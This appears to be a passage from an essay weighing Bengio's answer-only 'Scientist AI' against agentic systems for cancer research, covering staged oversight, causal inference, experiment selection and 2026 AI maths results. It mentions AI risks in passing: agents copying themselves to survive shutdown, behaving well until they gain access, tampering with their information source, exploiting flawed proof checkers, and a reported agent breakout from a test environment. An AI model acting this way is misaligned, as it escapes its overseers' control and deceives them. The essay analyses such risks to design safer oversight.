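3. Get the guardrail's estimate for this stage and add it to the total for the stages so far.
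4. Have human specialists and an unrelated AI system review the stage separately.
5. Carry it out at the smallest scale that could reveal a failure, in a form that staff can undo.
6. Compare the result with the written conditions, then continue, revise the plan or stop.

To test the DNA sequence, a laboratory would normally make a tiny amount of the protein it encodes, try it on cells and then on mice, give a low dose to a few volunteers, and only then start a large trial. If the oracle was wrong, the laboratory will probably find out from the cell tests, after spending a few thousand dollars.

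Some evidence supports writing the conditions in advance. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists set out what AI-written papers on open research problems would have to contain, before they had seen any of the papers. Checks based on those conditions agreed with all 41 expert verdicts on whether a paper had followed its assigned direction, but agreement on scientific quality was only about 69%. Conditions like these can settle whether a stage did what it was supposed to do, but an expert still needs to decide whether to go on.

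Stages also make some rules easier to enforce. Amer and colleagues contrast a guard, which examines a program before it runs, with a monitor, which watches each action and can stop the next one. A monitor can enforce a rule perfectly if it sees every action and an algorithm can tell which actions the rule forbids. An algorithm can tell which actions break the rule "Place no order above $5,000," but not which ones break "Do nothing that will eventually hurt someone." A laboratory would therefore benefit from turning as many of its worries as possible into limits on particular actions at each stage.

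If a dangerous plan has a 30% chance of passing each review, and the reviews are independent, it has about a 0.2% chance of passing all five. Real reviews are unlikely to be independent, because the same committee tends to miss the same things. Some dangers also stay hidden until the last stage. For example, an agent that behaves well until it has access to something it can use will pass every early test.

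The procedure relies on steps that staff can undo, but they may not be able to undo the creation of an agent. If it can copy itself to another computer, the copy may keep running after they switch off the original. The ministry should therefore refuse any stage that creates an agent with unknown aims, whatever the guardrail estimates. An agent's aims count as unknown unless its builders can show what they trained it to achieve, what actions it can take, and how it behaved when people tried to shut it down. Builders could meet that standard for a narrow program that proposes molecules to a chemist, but not for "an autonomous system that will direct the remaining research".

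This refusal has a practical advantage over the harm estimate, because reviewers who can't tell whether an agent is dangerous can usually tell whether the documents exist. It also applies when past data give no hint of the danger, which is when the guardrail is weakest. But the rule only keeps out agents that nobody has examined. An agent with complete documents can still be dangerous, because training can produce aims that its builders never intended and don't know about.

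Five six-month stages take two and a half years, and a patient who is dying now won't benefit from a plan that is still being tested in mice. People who go back to the system after every stage are also running the loop of questions and actions by hand, so the safety of the process depends on a committee that can say no. Amer and colleagues write that a token human approval step is not responsible oversight, and that the people responsible need the information, time and authority to challenge a result or suspend the system. Even a committee with that authority may not use it after approving 40 stages in a row, with a rival laboratory two stages ahead.

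## Whether answer-only systems can solve open problems

A ministry would go through all these stages only if the system could tell it something that cancer researchers don't already know. Some critics doubt that it could, arguing that an AI that never acts can't learn cause and effect, and that even if it could, AIs that run their own experiments would learn faster.

### Two theories that fit the same data

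The forum post that raised the cancer objection also makes the causal argument, and mentions Judea Pearl, a pioneer in the statistical study of cause and effect. According to the post, a learner that takes no actions and makes no causal assumptions can't work out from data why two things tend to occur together. The first might cause the second, the second might cause the first, something else might cause both, or somebody might have collected the data in a biased way.

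Suppose researchers have measured a certain protein in a huge number of tumours, with these invented results:

| | Tumour grows fast | Tumour grows slowly |
|---|---|---|
| High protein | 40% | 10% |
| Low protein | 10% | 40% |

In theory A, the protein drives growth. Half of all tumours have a high level of the protein, and 80% of those grow fast, compared with 20% of the rest. In theory B, fast growth makes a tumour produce the protein. Half of all tumours grow fast, and 80% of those have a high level, compared with 20% of the slow ones. Both theories give the four numbers in the table, so measuring another million tumours wouldn't help to choose between them.

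Theories A and B make different predictions about a drug that lowers the protein in every tumour. Theory A predicts that the share of tumours growing fast will fall from 50% to 20%, while theory B predicts that it will stay at 50%. If theory B is right, a company that believed theory A could spend years developing a drug that doesn't work.

An honest predictor can average the two theories' predictions instead of choosing between them. If it assigns the theories equal probability, it will predict that 35% of treated tumours will grow fast. That answer is reasonable but not much use to a company deciding whether to make the drug.

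The objection is right about this table, but it is much weaker when the data include most of what scientists have published, because a learner can use the results of other people's actions. If a laboratory has already used the drug to lower the protein in mice, its report helps to distinguish the theories. Some people may also inherit a gene variant that keeps the protein low, and only theory A predicts slower-growing tumours in them.

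A commenter on the post thought that good causal assumptions were easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The post's writer replied that the first assumption doesn't solve much, and that a system relying on the second would be indexing human knowledge instead of doing science. The reply seems too harsh on the first assumption. If old medical records show that the protein rises weeks before growth speeds up, that counts against theory B even if nobody has ever noticed the pattern. But a system can't find such a pattern unless somebody took the measurements, and for a new drug target often nobody has.

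More computing power doesn't fill this gap. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to train their system partly on artificial data generated from its own theories. They compared this with AlphaGo, which became better than any human at the board game Go by learning from games generated from the rules. But the rules of Go are short and already known. In the tumour example, the system could simulate a million drug trials, half from each theory, and would still assign the theories equal probability.

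Bengio and colleagues accept in the 2026 paper that their framework contains causal models that cannot be told apart. In their example, it makes no difference whether an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds or the reverse. But the direction of causation matters a great deal for the protein, and somebody has to do an experiment to establish it.

### Choosing the next experiment

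Bengio replies that the AI can choose the experiments and people can run them. In the research cycle that the 2025 paper describes, the system keeps several theories that fit the data and proposes experiments to help tell them apart. People carry out or simulate those experiments, the results are added to the data, and the cycle repeats.

The system favours experiments with a high information gain, meaning that the result is likely to reduce the uncertainty about which theory is correct. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, in bits. A result with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on has entropy

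H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The information gain is then

gain = H(result) − average of H(result | theory).

The first term is how unpredictable the result is now. The second is how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew the right theory. Subtracting the second term removes ordinary randomness, which gives no information about the theories.

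Suppose a laboratory lowers the protein in one mouse with a tumour, and the predictions for patients also hold for mice. The tumour has a 35% chance of growing fast, so the result has an entropy of 0.93 bits. The entropy would be 0.72 bits if theory A were known to be right and 1 bit if theory B were, which averages 0.86. The gain is about 0.07 bits. Other experiments do better or worse:

| Experiment | Chance under theory A | Chance under theory B | Information gain |
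|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether one more untreated tumour grows fast | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Lower the protein in one mouse and see whether its tumour grows fast | 20% | 50% | 0.07 bits |
| Lower the protein in 20 mice and see whether six or fewer tumours grow fast | 91% | 6% | 0.63 bits |

Any experiment here could provide at most 1 bit of information, because there are only two theories and they start out equally likely. If six or fewer of the 20 tumours grow fast, the probability of theory A rises from 50% to 94%. If more than six do, the probability of theory B rises to 92%.

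Real laboratories have far too many possible experiments to score one by one. The 2025 paper therefore proposes training a second network to suggest experiments, choosing more informative ones more often. To produce training examples, the system would pick a candidate experiment, pick a theory from the posterior, and simulate the result the theory predicts.

Information gain doesn't account for cost or harm. Giving everyone on Earth a tumour, as Russell's machine did, would be extremely informative, so the paper says the guardrail should check proposed experiments. It also says the system might try to tamper with the source of its information. To prevent this, it suggests excluding such tampering from the allowed experiments and treating the AI's own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

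The part of the system that chooses experiments for what people will learn from them is selecting for an outcome, so it is slightly agentic by the definition used here. But that outcome is much narrower than curing cancer, and a person can refuse any experiment.

The predictor must also receive the results without being rewarded for them, so under the rules of the 2026 paper they can join its training data only in a later run. Retraining a large network after every 20 mice would be very slow, but in the meantime the scaffold can include each new result as evidence in the next question, so the predictor could update its answer about the drug the same day.

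### Answers that take research to find

Some questions need no experiment but are still too hard for anyone to answer in an afternoon of thought. In their 2012 reply to Karnofsky, the institute's researchers gave the Rubik's Cube as an example. Nobody can solve every position in 20 moves with innate planning ability alone. To do that, researchers had to study the puzzle's structure and write a program that works quite differently from a human brain.

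The researchers concluded that an oracle that improves on humanity's best solutions must be able to do original computer science and write its own code. A plan to cure cancer would presumably require at least as much. This contradicts Karnofsky's picture of a simple prediction program running on faster hardware. But it doesn't show that an AI has to act in the world to do research, since the researchers who worked on the cube used mathematics and a cluster of computers.

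Someone or something still has to decide what to try next during a long search. The 2026 design leaves these decisions to the scaffold, which can search databases, run simulations, call other programs and execute code. For the cube, the scaffold could collect several ideas for a solving program, ask the predictor which is most likely to work, run that one, and include the output in the next question.

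Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for using a tool. The tool must make the answer to the current question more accurate, its output must reach the predictor only as evidence, and using it must not train the predictor to steer the world. If a neural network learns which tools to call, developers should reward it for bringing the predictor's answers closer to the posterior, not for what happens afterwards.

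A non-agentic predictor can use tools such as a library or a calculator, despite the complaint that it would have to work without them. However, it can't learn to use them by trial and error, only from records of how tools have behaved in the past.

Permission to run code also deserves more caution than permission to search a database. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). An auditor would need to know what each tool can reach and why the AI called it.

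### Competition from agents

Even if an answer-only system can do science, developers may prefer one that acts. The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be better than tools both at getting things done and at learning. The shortest argument is that an agent can always choose only to communicate, so if it has enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool on any problem, and sometimes better.

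This doesn't show how large the advantage is. Many of the useful actions on Gwern's list also happen inside the computer, such as concentrating on part of the input, spending longer on a hard question or picking the most useful training examples. An answer-only system can do all of these, but it can't run experiments in the outside world and adjust them as the results arrive. Gwern points out that a trial whose results are analysed along the way can often stop after a fraction of the usual number of patients, and that well-chosen adaptive designs can gain 50% or more over naive ones.

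People can run an adaptive experiment on an AI's advice, so an agent's advantage is mostly speed. Suppose one compound out of 1,024 works, even when mixed with others. A laboratory can find it in ten tests by testing half the remaining compounds together each time. An answer-only system can suggest which half to test next, but the laboratory's staff take a day to read and approve each suggestion. If a test takes two weeks, the search takes 150 days, compared with 140 for an agent. If a test takes one minute, the agent finishes in ten minutes and the staff need about ten days.

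Gwern makes the same point with Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the slowest step limits a whole process. If a human supervisor accounts for half of a trading program's decision time, the program can at most double its speed while the supervisor stays. That is a crippling handicap in the stock market, but in a cancer trial the slow step is usually waiting for patients, so removing the supervisor would save very little time.

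AI research gives quick feedback, more like the stock market than a cancer trial, because a programmer can test many ideas in minutes or hours. Developers who let agents do this research could build better models sooner, and those models might then overtake an answer-only system in biology too. According to the forum post, laboratories whose AIs are free to explore will always be ahead of Bengio's team. "Always" is too strong, but those laboratories could get ahead through faster AI research even if their agents weren't much faster at medicine.

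Human approval may also stop improving the results. Gwern reports that from around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. A committee that can't understand a research plan may similarly reject good steps as often as bad ones.

One reply to Gwern is that tools and agents will specialise. On this view, training a very large model to predict fixed data is still the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence, and developers can build agents on top of it. If so, an honest predictor might compete with agents in the part of the work that uses the most computing power. The important question is then how much of a modern model's ability comes from prediction and how much from later training on rewards, and the recent results in mathematics bear on it.

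### What happened in mathematics

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of new results from an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 major math problems (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single AI agent.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. The model therefore made publishable progress on roughly 9% of the problems. If the failures took as long as the successes, the model used about 32 hours of computing per success, which is still very little for a problem that mathematicians had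 left open.

The AI found the proofs, while people chose the problems, organised the manuscripts, and edited one paper, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it easier to read. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* says that about 42% of the main results are also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

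These results show that a system can do original research without acting in the outside world. A person can ask for a proof and receive one without letting the AI do anything else. A few days earlier, ETV Bharat reports, Meta said that its model Muse Spark had helped mathematicians write six papers that solved five open problems. They had used an ordinary chat window.

The Navier–Stokes problem took a very different effort. It asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's agents proved in September that they can. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* gives the scale:

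- Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations.
- OpenAI then put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and they found the proof after 88 hours.
- Those agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.
- Another AI model spent 17 more hours putting the proof into Lean.

Each agent sent about 270 messages and wrote 13 million tokens on average. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, according to KSL. People chose the problem and decided how many agents to use.

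The system still took one question and returned one answer, but within it thousands of programs chose what to try, read each other's results and tried again, much like the repeated questions of the cancer laboratory's program. OpenAI says the same model was used for both this proof and the October manuscripts. A single prompt was enough for hundreds of problems, but the company used a large organised search for the most famous one. Nobody has shown whether one copy of the model could have solved it alone with more time.

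### How OpenAI trained the models

A model that answers a single question about number theory can still be agentic, because it may have been rewarded for reaching goals throughout its training. These results would be evidence for Scientist AI only if they came from a model trained roughly the way Bengio proposes.

The reports on the manuscripts describe how OpenAI used the model but say little about how the model was trained. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems "in less than a month of training", but that doesn't show what the training rewarded.

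OpenAI probably used reinforcement learning for the 2026 model, but that is a guess based on the company's earlier practice. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Decoder reported that its development drew on recent advances in reinforcement learning. The model was answer-only during the test, since it had no internet access or tools and produced only text, but it had not been trained to be non-agentic.

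A model rewarded for correct proofs can't increase its reward by changing a market or persuading a minister, because a proof's validity depends only on its text. By MacDermott's reasoning, such training should be less likely to produce a dangerous agent than years of training that rewards the model for raising a company's share price. But it still teaches the model to search for whatever output gets the reward, and a flawed checker would reward proofs that exploit the flaw.

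The mathematical results are therefore good evidence that a system whose only output is an answer can solve open problems, but not that a predictor trained without rewards could do so. Researchers could test this by training two models with the same data and computing power, one by Bengio's method and one with rewards for correct proofs, and giving both the same open problems. The first model could use a scaffold to organise its search. If it solved nearly as many problems as the second, Gwern's argument would be much weaker in mathematics.

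### What happened in biomedicine

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs, so an AI's answer to a biological question must be tested in a laboratory before anyone can call it a discovery.

Google's Co-Scientist, introduced in February 2025, produces research proposals. It uses several copies of a language model to suggest hypotheses, criticise them and rank them against each other. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it why certain pieces of DNA that spread with the help of viruses turn up in many different species of bacteria. Two days later, its top suggestion was that these pieces of DNA use the tails of different viruses to enter different species.

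Penadés's team had reached the same conclusion after years of work but had not yet published it. The team had, however, reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, which gave the AI an important part of the answer. The AI still proposed the hypothesis much faster than the team had, but people had already chosen and run the experiments that confirmed it.

Co-Scientist also suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Researchers tested some of them on leukaemia cells, and several slowed the cells' growth at doses that could be used in patients. Suggesting drugs for researchers to test is close to what an answer-only system is meant to do. The tests showed an effect only on cells in a dish, though, and many drugs that pass such tests later fail in people.

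Biomni, an AI agent that researchers at Stanford University presented in 2025, does more of the work itself. It chooses among biological databases and software, then writes and runs code to analyse data. In one test it wrote instructions for inserting a piece of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes. A scientist still had to do the physical work, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA was in the right place. Because the procedure is routine, the test showed that Biomni could plan competent laboratory work, but not that it could discover something new.

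Answers can also be useful when most of them are wrong, as long as they are cheap to test in the laboratory. Suppose an AI designs new proteins to bind to a target on tumour cells, and one in ten does (an invented rate). If the designs succeed independently, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has an 88% chance of finding at least one that binds. But a binding test doesn't show whether the protein can reach the tumour and affect it without harming the rest of the body.

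Finding out whether a drug does all this is slow and expensive. A model working on mathematics can try thousands of ideas and have a computer reject the bad ones. With a cancer drug, each rejection may take weeks of tests on cells, animals or patients. This also limits reinforcement learning, because an agent that needs a million attempts to learn something can't make them in a hospital. The training that has worked well in mathematics may therefore give agents less of an advantage in medicine.

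### Answers and experiments in cancer research

An answer-only system could help with most of the decisions in cancer research, such as which protein to attack, which molecule to make, which patients to include in a trial and what the results mean. But most of the time and money goes into making the molecule, testing it on cells and animals, and treating patients to see what happens.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt to develop a drug takes two years of decisions and eight years of experiments and trials, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. Each successful drug then takes an average of ten attempts, which may run in parallel and add up to 20 years of decisions and 80 years of experiments and trials. The decisions, which are the part an AI could supply as answers, make up a fifth of the work.

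An AI that made every decision instantly would reduce the total from 100 years to 80. An AI that took as long as people, but chose well enough for three attempts in ten to succeed, would reduce it to about 33. Good answers can therefore save far more time than people spend making the decisions, because they prevent experiments on drugs that were never going to work. Even so, each attempt in this example would take at least eight years.

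Choosing the right drugs would require knowledge of human biology that may not exist yet. If the published data already point to those drugs but nobody has combined the findings, as with Penadés's bacteria, an answer-only system could find them. If the data can't settle the question, as with the table of tumours, the system can only suggest an experiment that would, and people would have to run it.

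An agent in charge of laboratory robots could shorten the wait. Cutting it from eight years to six would save 20 of the original 100 years, which is as much as instant decisions would save but far less than better choices would. The agent would have a larger advantage if its extra experiments also led to better choices, but an answer-only system could learn from the same results once somebody recorded them.
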